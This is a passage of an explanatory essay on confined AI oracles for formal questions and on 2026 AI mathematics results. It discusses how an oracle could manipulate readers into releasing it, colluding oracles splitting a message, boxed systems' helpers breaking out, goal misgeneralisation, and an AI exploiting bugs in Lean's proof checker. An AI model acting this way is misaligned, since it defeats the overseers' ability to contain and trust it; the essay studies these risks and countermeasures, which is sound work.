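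Armstrong and Levinstein get around this by exempting the answer from the penalty. If the signal fails, a random generator sends a message instead, and the AI compares worlds that contain the same message. An oracle is then not penalized for the effects of its answer, but it is still penalized for seizing computers. They call the exempt answer an "unsafe output channel" because the penalty does not make the message safe. With a formal oracle, the scoring program and the limits on choice would have to make it safe.

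Yudkowsky thought that a large penalty could itself cause a disaster. When Armstrong presented an early version on LessWrong, Yudkowsky predicted that the AI would use nanotechnology on a massive scale to undo its accidental effects and return the world to the course it would have taken without the AI. Suppose an oracle answers "yes", the reader sneezes, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. If the oracle discovered this, it would destroy Florida itself, imitating the hurricane as closely as possible.

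A commenter replied that the AI can always do nothing. If u lies between 0 and 1 and doing nothing has no penalty, then no plan with a penalty above 1 is worth carrying out, and massive nanotechnology would surely have a penalty above 1. The sneeze has no penalty either, because so many other unpredictable events affect hurricanes that, as far as the oracle can tell, the sneeze leaves their probability unchanged.

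Another reader found a case that this reply doesn't cover. A yes-or-no answer might settle a theorem that physicists need for a new energy technology. The oracle could foresee that effect, and refusing to answer would also reveal information. If every option, including refusing, carries a large penalty, a vast effort to cancel the effects might in fact incur the smallest one.

Exempting the answer deals with this case, because the new technology appears in both worlds the AI compares. The comparison becomes far-fetched for a long proof, because a random generator would almost never produce one. The first commenter proposed instead to count only changes during the next hour and keep the answer sealed until the hour was over. Yudkowsky asked what the penalty would then add to an AI that cared only about the next hour. The commenter said it would discourage a breakout within the hour, but agreed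 that it wouldn't prevent a malicious answer. So Yudkowsky's objection still applies wherever a designer forgets to exempt some large effect that the AI can foresee.

Later penalties measure what remains possible instead of comparing facts about the world. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2018):

R = (1/N) Σₛ max(0, ρ₀(s) − ρ(s))

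The sum runs over all N possible states of the world. ρ(s) measures, from 0 to 1, how easily the system can now reach state s, and ρ₀(s) is what that value would be if the system had done nothing. Breaking a vase brings a large penalty because every state with an intact vase becomes unreachable. The penalty for moving the vase is small, since the system can move it back.

Alexander Turner and colleagues replaced states with goals in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). The system receives several auxiliary goals, which can be random, and tries to maximise

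r(s, a) − (λ/c) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Here r(s, a) is the ordinary reward for action a in situation s, λ has the same role as μ, and c is a scaling factor. Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the system could do on goal i after taking the action, and ∅ means doing nothing.

The difference between these two penalties matters for an oracle. Seizing a thousand computers makes few states harder to reach, so relative reachability may not penalise it. But the extra computers would help with almost any goal, and attainable utility preservation penalises gains as well as losses. If they raised the system's prospects on each of five goals from 10 to 40, the changes would add up to 150. Armstrong later described a loophole in which the system could build a helper that gains the power while the system's own abilities stay the same.

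Both teams tested their penalties in small grid worlds, simple games in which an agent moves between squares and can, for example, get a box permanently stuck in a corner. Turner and colleagues later used a larger game, SafeLife, where preserving the agent's ability to pursue a single random goal was enough to prevent many side effects. The agents in these games couldn't answer questions or acquire computers, so the results are weak evidence about how the penalties would work on a powerful oracle.

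### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

Designers could also try to arrange things so that an oracle gains nothing by influencing people. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume the worst about the oracle. It is arbitrarily intelligent, it tries only to maximise its reward, and at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it. Their counterfactual oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Suppose the user wants to know a company's profit next year, F:

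1. The oracle gives an answer, o, and a random device decides whether to hide it.
2. Usually the device lets the answer through. The oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.
3. Occasionally the device hides the answer from everyone for good. An automatic system waits for the company's results and gives the oracle a reward of −(F − o)².

A manipulative answer works only on people who read it, and the oracle gets zero reward whenever someone reads its answer, whatever it wrote. Its best strategy is therefore to report the average profit it expects if nobody reads the forecast.

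Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody read the forecast, the companies earned 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If people read it, a company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error on unread forecasts fell to zero, but its error on forecasts that people read did not. A company that would have earned 6 without a forecast earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6, whereas a forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The experiment makes clear what the oracle's answers mean, but it can't show that the design prevents manipulation, because the network was far too simple to manipulate anyone.

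Heitzig objects that such an oracle describes the wrong world, since anyone reading the forecast is in a world where somebody has read it. The design also requires users who want to know whether a medical treatment works to have it tested even when the device hides the answer. And if they respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle, the first may predict this and forecast a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer.

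Formal questions avoid most of these complications. A scoring program can grade a proof immediately, so nobody has to hide answers permanently or wait for events to show whether they were right. The designers can grade every answer, end the oracle's run and only then read what it wrote, so its reward can't depend on what readers do.

This protects only against an oracle that cares about that reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) discusses goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that produces the right behaviour during training but different behaviour later. An oracle that had come to care about some outcome in the outside world could still choose its answers to bring that outcome about.

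### Answers from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design restricts the oracle to picking an answer from a list drawn up by the user. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no", so the oracle can convey only one bit of information. If it picks which of 1,000 companies' shares will do best next week, it can convey about ten bits.

People always read this oracle's answer, so its forecasts could be self-fulfilling. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions where giving the answer doesn't change which answer is best. A share tip that raises a price by 1% usually wouldn't change the best answer. But if a tip could turn any of the 1,000 companies into the winner, the oracle's answer would determine which company won.

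Several short answers can also add up to a dangerous long one. Suppose a five-bit answer is safe, but the user's question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs ten bits. The user might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. Each oracle can choose from only 32 options, all harmless on their own, but nobody has vetted the 1,024 combinations. The two oracles could each supply half of a message that leads to their release. To prevent this, the user should verify and reward the first half before asking for the second.

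The short list doesn't suit most formal questions. A proof is much too long to put on one. If the user asks only whether a proof exists, a program can no longer check the answer. Asking for the proof one symbol at a time gives the oracle back the freedom of choice that the list removed. The method works better for decisions that people already make from a list, such as which research project to fund. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the oracle's choice and a random one, and rewarding the oracle by how much better its project does.

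### Keeping the oracle ignorant

An oracle that knew nothing about people would find it hard to use its choice of answers against them. In *The Friendly AI Game*, Slepnev proposed putting an AI in a toy universe such as the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. The AI would start out certain that nothing else existed. Its only goal would be to spell out the answer to a formal question at a particular spot on the grid. People would run the simulation for a long time, then stop it and look at that spot.

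One reader objected that the AI might break out without realising it, by exploiting what it took for a hidden feature of its own universe. Slepnev replied that it would start with an exact mathematical description of that universe and give no probability to hidden features. Another reader worried that a cosmic ray could flip a bit in the real computer, and that the AI might explain the broken rule by concluding that its universe was part of a larger one. Computing every cell several times and halting if the results disagreed would make this very unlikely. Stopping the AI from building helpers that didn't share its certainty seems harder. They might work out that their universe was part of a larger one, overthrow the original AI and pursue their own goals.

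Someone also asked why the AI needed a simulated universe, when a theorem prover could answer the same questions and improve its own code without one. Slepnev's reason was that a simulated universe gives "actions" and "goals" an exact meaning.

Evan Hubinger's *An Overview of 11 Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI* (2020) includes a less exotic version, STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on problems in mathematics, science and engineering, and inspect its internal workings to make sure it wasn't reasoning about anything else. The model could do a great deal of technical work but would be of little use for tasks that require understanding people.

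Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant set out the case for avoiding models of humans in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). One of their reasons is that if developers train a system to produce what people approve of, people's approval is no longer an independent test of it, because the system may have learned to win approval without deserving it. They also recognised that it is difficult to keep a system ignorant of people, since it can learn about them from the tasks they give it. For instance, a library of formal conjectures contains evidence about what mathematicians find interesting and how they write.

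Developers have largely trained their models on the kind of human writing that STEM AI would exclude. GPT-5.2 Pro, which extended the argument on Erdős problem 728, is a general language model that learned from such writing.

### Prediction without goals

In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed building the Scientist AI, a system that would have extensive knowledge of people but no goals. It would combine a world model that generates theories to explain data with a question-answering machine that uses those theories to calculate probabilities. To avoid self-fulfilling forecasts, it could predict what would happen in an imaginary world where it doesn't exist or has no influence.

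Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, has since developed the idea. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides agency into intelligence, goals and the range of actions available, and aims to keep the intelligence while restricting the other two. Its design pairs a generator, which proposes hypotheses and arguments, with an estimator, which judges how probable they are. The design allows the generator to produce misleading or self-serving arguments as long as the estimator is neutral. This resembles a formal oracle whose answers go through a scoring program, but the estimator is a trained neural network, so users have to trust its probabilities.

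Two features of the training are supposed to keep the system from acquiring goals. One is contextualisation, which turns "the Earth is flat" into "this website stated in 2025 that the Earth is flat". The new sentence is true even though the original is false, and the system has to work out for itself whether the Earth is flat. It treats people's ambitions and attempts to persuade as things to explain, whereas a model that learns to continue human text may learn to imitate them.

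The other feature is consequence invariance, which means that the effects of the predictions never influence training. The system is trained on a fixed dataset, and developers may not choose between versions of it by how they perform in the world. A company that kept whichever version its customers liked best would break this rule. A theorem prover whose training depends only on whether Lean accepts its proofs comes close to following it, because what readers later do with a proof does not affect the training.

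Bengio and colleagues give this a mathematical form. Roughly, if two futures are equally likely in advance and differ only in ways that the past doesn't determine, the predictor must treat them alike. In the example of the moving marker, left and right are mirror images, so the forecast at position −3 must mirror the forecast at position 3. This rules out steering the marker to position 10 from both sides, but not steering it to position 0, which is its own mirror image.

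Their main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the probability of some specified harm too far, even with a safeguard that withholds risky answers:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

To define R, they sort all possible predictors into bands by training error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

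The proof takes only a few lines, so the main question is whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Suppose the predictor is meant to block harmful replies from a mental-health chatbot, and that harming 100 users would take 100 wrong judgements about each of them. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

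However, the illustration assumes that errors are independent, which is its weak point, because a neural network's errors often have a common cause. A predictor that had learned the false rule "slow persuasion is harmless" might make all 10,000 errors at once, and such predictors could be far more common than one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The design requires training on many questions about safety, which should expose a rule like that, but only experiments can settle whether it would expose enough of them. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar error. This search could refute the claim that R is small if it found many, but it couldn't prove the claim by finding none.

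Even if the claim holds, it concerns only hidden goals in the predictor itself. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built around the predictor.

The experiments have barely begun. Contextualisation is so far a list of requirements, without a finished method for carrying it out. LawZero's *Research* lists an experiment in which existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could often detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity, but this didn't test the Scientist AI. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the system's core components. In an interview with Bengio, the podcast host Rob Wiblin discussed the objection that the Scientist AI may arrive too late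 to matter, because other AI is advancing so quickly and at such expense.

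## What have such systems done for mathematics and science so far?

Nobody has yet built a formal oracle and shown that it affects the world only through its answers, but systems that search for whatever scores best on an exact test have existed for several years. Two of the best known are AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve, both built by Google DeepMind. AlphaProof's test is whether Lean accepts a proof, while AlphaEvolve can use any scoring program the user writes.

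### Searching for a proof

Lean treats an unfinished proof as a list of goals. Suppose the goal is to show that n² + n is even for every whole number n. The user can enter a command, called a tactic, that splits this into two easier goals, one for even n and one for odd n. In the even case, n = 2k, so n² + n = 2(2k² + k), and a tactic for routine algebra finishes the proof of that goal. The odd case works the same way. The whole proof is complete when no goals remain.

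This makes proving a theorem rather like a one-player board game, and AlphaProof plays it much as DeepMind's AlphaZero played chess. Hubert and colleagues (2025) describe the design in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. A neural network reads the current goals, suggests tactics and estimates how far the proof is from completion. A search program tries the suggestions in Lean and spends most of its time on the most promising lines of proof. The network then trains on the proofs and refutations the search completes, so its suggestions improve.

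The network needed far more practice problems than people had written in Lean, so the team used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. Mistranslations did little harm, because the network could still learn from a correct proof of a mistranslated statement. For a very hard problem, AlphaProof can also generate many variations, such as special cases, and train on those first.

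People translated the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad into Lean, and AlphaProof solved three of them, including the hardest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved completely. The contestants had nine hours in total, while AlphaProof took two to three days on each of its hardest problems. A separate geometry system solved a fourth problem, and the combined score was high enough for a silver medal.

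DeepMind moved on to open problems with AlphaProof Nexus, which resolved the nine Erdős statements whose ambiguities Adamczewski and Bloom sorted out. Aaronson's *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* notes that the system wrote all of its proofs in Lean. Other companies now compete with DeepMind. A system called Axiom Prover is in first place on Lean's public leaderboard of hard problems, with 264 solved.

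### Searching for a better program

AlphaEvolve works on problems where an answer can be partly right. Novikov and colleagues (2025) set out its procedure in *AlphaEvolve*:

1. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a scoring program.
2. AlphaEvolve shows a language model some of the best programs so far and asks for improvements.
3. It runs each new program and scores it, often with cheap tests first so that hopeless candidates cost little.
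4. It stores the good ones, along with some variety, and goes back to step 2.

One of AlphaEvolve's first successes was a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 grids of numbers, known as matrices. The school method uses 64 multiplications, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, uses 49. AlphaEvolve's method uses 48 and works for complex numbers, and anyone can confirm it by expanding the formulas. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered about 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. The scoring program for that problem was a simulator, which might not have matched the real data centres (a formalisation gap), so Google had to try the rule on real machines.

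This kind of search depends on partial credit. A program that beats its Go opponent in 30% of games is a useful step towards one that wins 60%. But a scoring program that returned 1 for the right password and 0 for every other would leave AlphaEvolve guessing, because all wrong passwords would score the same. The box in Christiano's thought experiment is intelligent enough to get around many such difficulties, while AlphaEvolve has only its language model's suggestions and the scores of earlier attempts to work with.

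The two designs can also work in sequence. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. One was to find small sets of points that contain a line in every direction, in a geometry with finitely many points. AlphaEvolve found a construction, a general language model wrote a proof that it worked, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean.

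### The results of 2026

General models produced the most famous results of 2026. In May, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine called this the first historically significant proof by an AI. On 1 August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) reported ten more results, in fields from geometry to cryptography.

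OpenAI began training another internal model on 28 August and announced on 8 September that the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for a solution. By 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the same model had resolved more than 100 other open problems. That month, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. The best score had been about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025.

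On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, picked out a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture as one of the most important. A unique game is a colouring puzzle in which each rule links two points, and the colour of either point determines the colour of the other. If every rule can be satisfied, a solution is easy to find by choosing a colour for one point, following the consequences, and trying another colour if they clash. The conjecture, now a theorem, is that the puzzle becomes extremely hard when even a small share of the rules must be broken. With enough colours, it is NP-hard (at least as hard as SAT) to tell a puzzle where 99% of the rules can hold from one where at most 1% can.

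The theorem matters because many practical problems are equally hard to approximate. One example is dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A fast method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the best possible number. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists a direct proof, from the same release, that guaranteeing any larger percentage is NP-hard. So unless P equals NP, researchers can stop looking for a fast method with a better guarantee.

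Another result, L = BPL, is about programs with very little memory. To find out whether two junctions in a maze are connected, a program can take random turns, storing only its position and the number of steps taken. After enough steps, it has almost certainly found a route if there is one. The theorem is that if a program can solve a yes-or-no problem with random choices and this little memory, another program can solve it without random choices, using similarly little memory. Most experts already believed this and had been trying to prove it for decades.

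The same release included a method of multiplying two n × n matrices in about n^(9/4) steps, compared with n³ for the school method. Doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8 instead of 8. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI proved in November that no method can have an exponent smaller than 9/4. AlphaEvolve could not have established that, because searching for better methods cannot show that none remain.

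A day earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had both proved that VP and VNP differ, an algebraic analogue of the claim that P and NP differ. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains the result using the determinant and the permanent, two ways of combining the numbers in an n-by-n grid. Their formulas are the same except that the determinant has some minus signs. A reasonably small circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the determinant, but the new proofs show that the permanent needs circuits whose size grows faster than any fixed power of n.

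### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. In its simplest form, it limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. A number near x has roughly a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, and adding up these chances gives an estimate of the number of primes below n. The hypothesis is that the error in this estimate is never much larger than √n. When n is a trillion, there are 37,607,912,018 primes below it, the estimate is off by about 38,000, and √n is a million.

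Claude, Anthropic's general model, had already found a related result in August, after someone asked it to resolve the hypothesis itself. Anthropic called that result an unintended by-product. A proof in October showed that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function (the points where it equals zero, apart from some well-understood ones) lie within 3/8 of the line on which they would all lie if the hypothesis were true. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a complete proof of the hypothesis made with Claude. It also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns a family of similar functions.

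Alpöge's announcement gives some idea of who did what. The proof derives from Sergei Stepanov's method for an easier version of the problem, counting the solutions of certain equations. Stepanov constructed a function that equals zero at every solution "with multiplicity", like x³ at x = 0, which counts as three zeros. A function of limited complexity has a limited number of zeros, so if each solution accounts for many of them, there can't be many solutions. Multiplicity is hard to imitate with whole numbers. Alpöge had a way of combining two ideas in a toy problem and guided the work to the right analogous situation. Claude then proposed repeating a certain construction about √X times for a sum of length X, with each repetition imitating one more degree of multiplicity. Claude also did most of the technical work that followed, and Alpöge says it "far outpaced me near the finish line".

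The finished proof has about 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody could have refereed it by reading, but other mathematicians confirmed within a day that it was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks (Mathlib is Lean's main mathematical library):

1. The formal statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
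2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the proof was exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers by different programmers, in different languages, accepted the export. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem, assuming that set theory is sound.

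The first and third checks guard against misstated theorems, which have spoiled many smaller results. The others guard against an AI tampering with the test instead of solving the problem. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, warned that Lean has had bugs that allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit its remaining flaws. The checkers worked from an exported copy that contained only the proof, so that any malicious code in the source files could not interfere. One independent checker took less than 28 minutes to check the whole proof, according to Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

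### Which results a machine has checked

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes and Unique Games proofs also have Lean versions. But OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes formal versions of "many of the proofs" in the October release, and the company's notes warn that some of the proofs without formal versions could have problems. Aaronson's post links only to a manuscript for L = BPL.

By late November, Aaronson knew of several AI results without Lean certificates that their makers had retracted, but of none with certificates. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, and the absence of retractions among certified results may partly reflect how little time has passed. Still,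 one would expect this pattern if the scoring program worked. Some mathematicians now wait for a Lean check before they publish. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) mentions that Tristan Buckmaster held back one result on fluid equations because its formal check hadn't finished.

None of these systems was a confined oracle. OpenAI used a general model, and Claude belongs to the same family of models that took unintended actions on real websites. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt to a single agent, and that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. That is quite close to asking a confined oracle a question and waiting for the answer. Alpöge, by contrast, worked with Claude for more than six weeks, which was more like a collaboration.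 In both cases, checking the proof in Lean did not limit what the model could do during the search.

### How much faster does research go?

A commenter on Aaronson's post about the Riemann hypothesis asked for cures for some diseases next, and perhaps a workable fusion reactor. The request is fair but harder to meet. To see why, it helps to divide research into five stages: choosing a question, formalising it, solving the formal version, testing the answer by experiment, and getting people to adopt it.

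A formal oracle speeds up the third stage. If that stage takes a fraction f of a project, and the oracle makes it s times as fast, then the whole project becomes

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

times as fast. Computer designers call this Amdahl's law. If 30% of a project is formal solving and that part becomes instant, the project runs 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as fast. A solver that is only ten times as fast as people already gives a factor of 1.37, so almost all of the benefit arrives long before the machine is perfect.

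Suppose a project to develop a new battery material takes 100 weeks: 10 to choose the question, 10 to formalise it, 30 to solve it, 35 for experiments and 15 for adoption. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the limits work.

| What improves | Weeks left | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 100 | 1 |
| Solving becomes instant | 70 | 1.43 |
| Formalising becomes instant too | 60 | 1.67 |
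| Experiments also take half as long | 42.5 | 2.35 |
| Experiments become instant too | 25 | 4 |

Pure mathematics has no laboratory stage, which is one reason it has changed much faster than chemistry. If formal solving were 90% of a mathematician's work, an instant solver would make the work ten times as fast.

The formalising stage has also sped up, at least for proofs. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimated that putting OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper into Lean by hand would take 132,800 hours, assuming about 40 hours for a page of an undergraduate textbook and 20 times as long for a page of research. OpenAI did it in 17 hours. Even if Cook's guess is ten times too high, the work would take a person 13,280 hours. But this figure is for translating an argument that already exists. The chemist in the earlier drug example still has to decide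 what the scoring program should measure. Even in mathematics, Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has put into Lean, warns that people must still check whether the formal statements match the originals.

### Measured effects

Researchers have begun to measure what happens when one stage of a project gets much faster. The best-known case in the natural sciences is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. A commenter on Christiano's post wanted to give the box this problem, among others. The problem isn't fully formal, because no program can check a predicted shape without experimental data. However, the organisers of a regular competition score predictions against shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 did so well in that competition that many biologists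 considered the main problem solved.

Laboratories still measure protein shapes, and AlphaFold's predictions help them do it. The Innovation Growth Lab, a group that studies innovation policy, estimated in 2025 that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures than comparable researchers who did not. When crystallographers fire X-rays at a protein crystal, the pattern they record lacks some of the information they need to reconstruct the shape. They have to start from a good guess, and AlphaFold often supplies one.

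By the formula above, AlphaFold would produce a 40% increase if it removed a little under 30% of the work. Some of the difference could instead be due to energetic laboratories taking up new tools sooner. A protein structure is an intermediate product, so the figure doesn't show that new medicines arrive 40% faster.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared AI's effects on different stages of software development. MIT Sloan's summary of their work, *AI boosts worker productivity*, reports that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. If writing code became 2.8 times as fast and everything else stayed the same, a 30% rise in releases would mean that writing code had been about 36% of the work. The rest would include deciding what to build, reviewing it and making sure that it works for customers. This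 estimate is rough, because developers may also use the extra code for experiments that they never meant to release. But it agrees with the general prediction that slower stages prevent most of the gain from reaching the final output.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found progress in one of those slower stages, choosing experiments. In eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model or a human expert designed the experiments and drew conclusions. The same coding agent ran every experiment, so that differences in programming skill would not affect the result. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

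This result is striking because many people had expected judgement about what to try next to remain a human strength. It's unclear how far it extends beyond AI research, where an experiment is a computer program and a model can learn from thousands of them, each with a clean result. Choosing experiments well could also reduce the number of cell cultures or clinical trials that medicine needs, but the remaining ones would still take as long as cells and patients take to respond.

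### A million years of thought per minute

The calculation with fixed stages may badly underestimate a machine as powerful as Christiano's box. A respondent in *Asking Precise Questions* imagined that the box could do in a minute what would take people a million years. What it could do for its users would then be limited only by what a million years of progress at the present pace could achieve, which the respondent expected to be "pretty much everything".

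A million years of thought doesn't shorten a five-year clinical trial, but the limit set by Amdahl's law can change because a team can change the stages of its project. With unlimited solving, it could simulate a reaction precisely enough to skip most of the experiments, or abandon projects with slow trials in favour of ones where almost everything is calculation. It could also ask for new simulation methods before it asked for a battery. In the table above, the experiments take 35 weeks because somebody planned the project around limited theory. With much better theory they might take five, which would raise the speed-up from 1.67 to 3.3.

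The events of 2026 give this view some support. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. Yudkowsky thought it much harder to dismiss the Riemann hypothesis as a famous problem that happened to suit AI, as sceptics had done with others, because people had named it in advance as a warning sign. A week before the proof, forecasters had expected a solution around 2035.

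However, it matters how long a test takes as well as how definite its result is. Lean can check a small proof in seconds, so a prover can learn from millions of attempts. A change to an AI system may take hours or weeks to evaluate. Doctors can also get a definite result on whether a drug extends people's lives, but each attempt takes years, and no model could learn by trial and error from a few dozen results. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest for AI research and considerably weaker for medicine.

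In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that how soon people feel the effects will depend mostly on human and organisational change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. This gap is to be expected if companies train models largely on problems that a program can score. Because of it, success on formal questions is a poor guide to how soon AI could manage a hospital or reform a school system. TasteVal is some evidence that the gap isn't permanent, because models improved quickly on its open-ended tasks. But those tasks came from AI research, and running a hospital depends much more on other people's cooperation.

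### Proofs that nobody understands

In mathematics, the adoption stage means understanding a result well enough to build on it. The Robbins conjecture was an early sign that this can be difficult, and the Unique Games proof is a much larger example. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson and had worked towards the conjecture for as long as he had known her, began reading the paper on the night OpenAI released it. She told him it felt "like something written by someone who’s on psychedelics". The argument uses a strange new code with a complicated recursive construction, and the citations were often irrelevant. Moshkovitz suspected that a more natural proof might exist.

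The Riemann proof is even harder to absorb. Alpöge also produced a version in ordinary prose but chose not to publish it. It came to more than 250,000 pages, and its first theorem began by observing that a number other than ½ is either greater or less than ½. Alpöge expects much shorter arguments to follow fairly quickly. Aaronson thinks people will probably take years to work out the ideas for themselves.

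People can also come to understand an AI's result quickly. Human mathematicians substantially improved on OpenAI's unit-distance counterexample within weeks, and it inspired several of them to construct a counterexample for a different problem almost entirely by themselves.

People can sometimes use a theorem without understanding its proof. For decades, number theorists have published results that begin "assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis", and those that need only the version Alpöge and Claude proved are now theorems. One is that a simple test using fewer than a million trial values can tell with certainty whether a 300-digit number is prime. But programmers already use a version with a few dozen random trial values, which is much faster and almost never wrong, so they mostly didn't need the guarantee that the proof provides.

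Many of the other results have equally small practical effects. OpenAI found a way to multiply large numbers that beats a barrier from the 1960s, but for numbers with a trillion digits, the theoretical saving is less than one part in a trillion. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson noted that another result, on building quantum operations, could have many uses if somebody had an efficient way to construct one of its ingredients, but the paper presenting that result doesn't provide one. AI also proved a conjecture that Aaronson had posed with Andris Ambainis. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that the proof would not change how anyone builds quantum computers. It only ruled out a kind of quantum speed-up that most experts had never believed in.

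AI may also make proofs quicker to understand. When Moshkovitz couldn't find the exact properties of one component of the Unique Games proof, she asked GPT-6 Astra, which assembled them from statements scattered across the paper. A formal oracle could do part of this work, for instance by finding a proof half as long.

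## Does faster technology mainly make irrecoverable catastrophe easier?

Vladimir Nesov's objection to the box applies even if it works perfectly. When a commenter on *Asking Precise Questions* suggested using it for protein folding and plasma containment, Nesov replied that these were only short-term benefits. He argued that progress "makes it easier to screw stuff up irrecoverably", so "advanced tech is the enemy".

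The reply is only a few sentences long. Spelled out, the argument seems to need four premises:

1. As technology advances, people gain more power to destroy.
2. Their wisdom and their ability to coordinate don't grow as fast.
3. Some of the resulting mistakes would be irrecoverable.
4. The distant future matters a great deal compared with benefits that arrive soon.

Nesov concluded that anyone who accepts the fourth premise shouldn't generally advance technology. The first three premises are claims about the world, but the fourth is a value judgment, as Nesov acknowledged, and it can decide the matter by itself. Suppose new cures would save 500 million lives over fifty years but add one percentage point to the chance of human extinction. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, so the added risk means an average loss of 80 million lives, and the cures are still worth developing.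 For someone who also counts a trillion people who might live later, the average loss is about ten billion lives, which far outweighs the benefit of the cures.

The commenter thought LessWrong was wrong about this and the rest of humanity right. A defender of that view could add that the benefits aren't all short-term. Knowing how proteins fold helps people design vaccines, which might stop a pandemic that would otherwise do permanent damage, and fusion power could slow global warming. Nesov also assumes that people would be safer if they held back. Economists have since disputed that assumption, and several philosophers and scientists have tried to make the first two premises more precise.

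### The urn of invention

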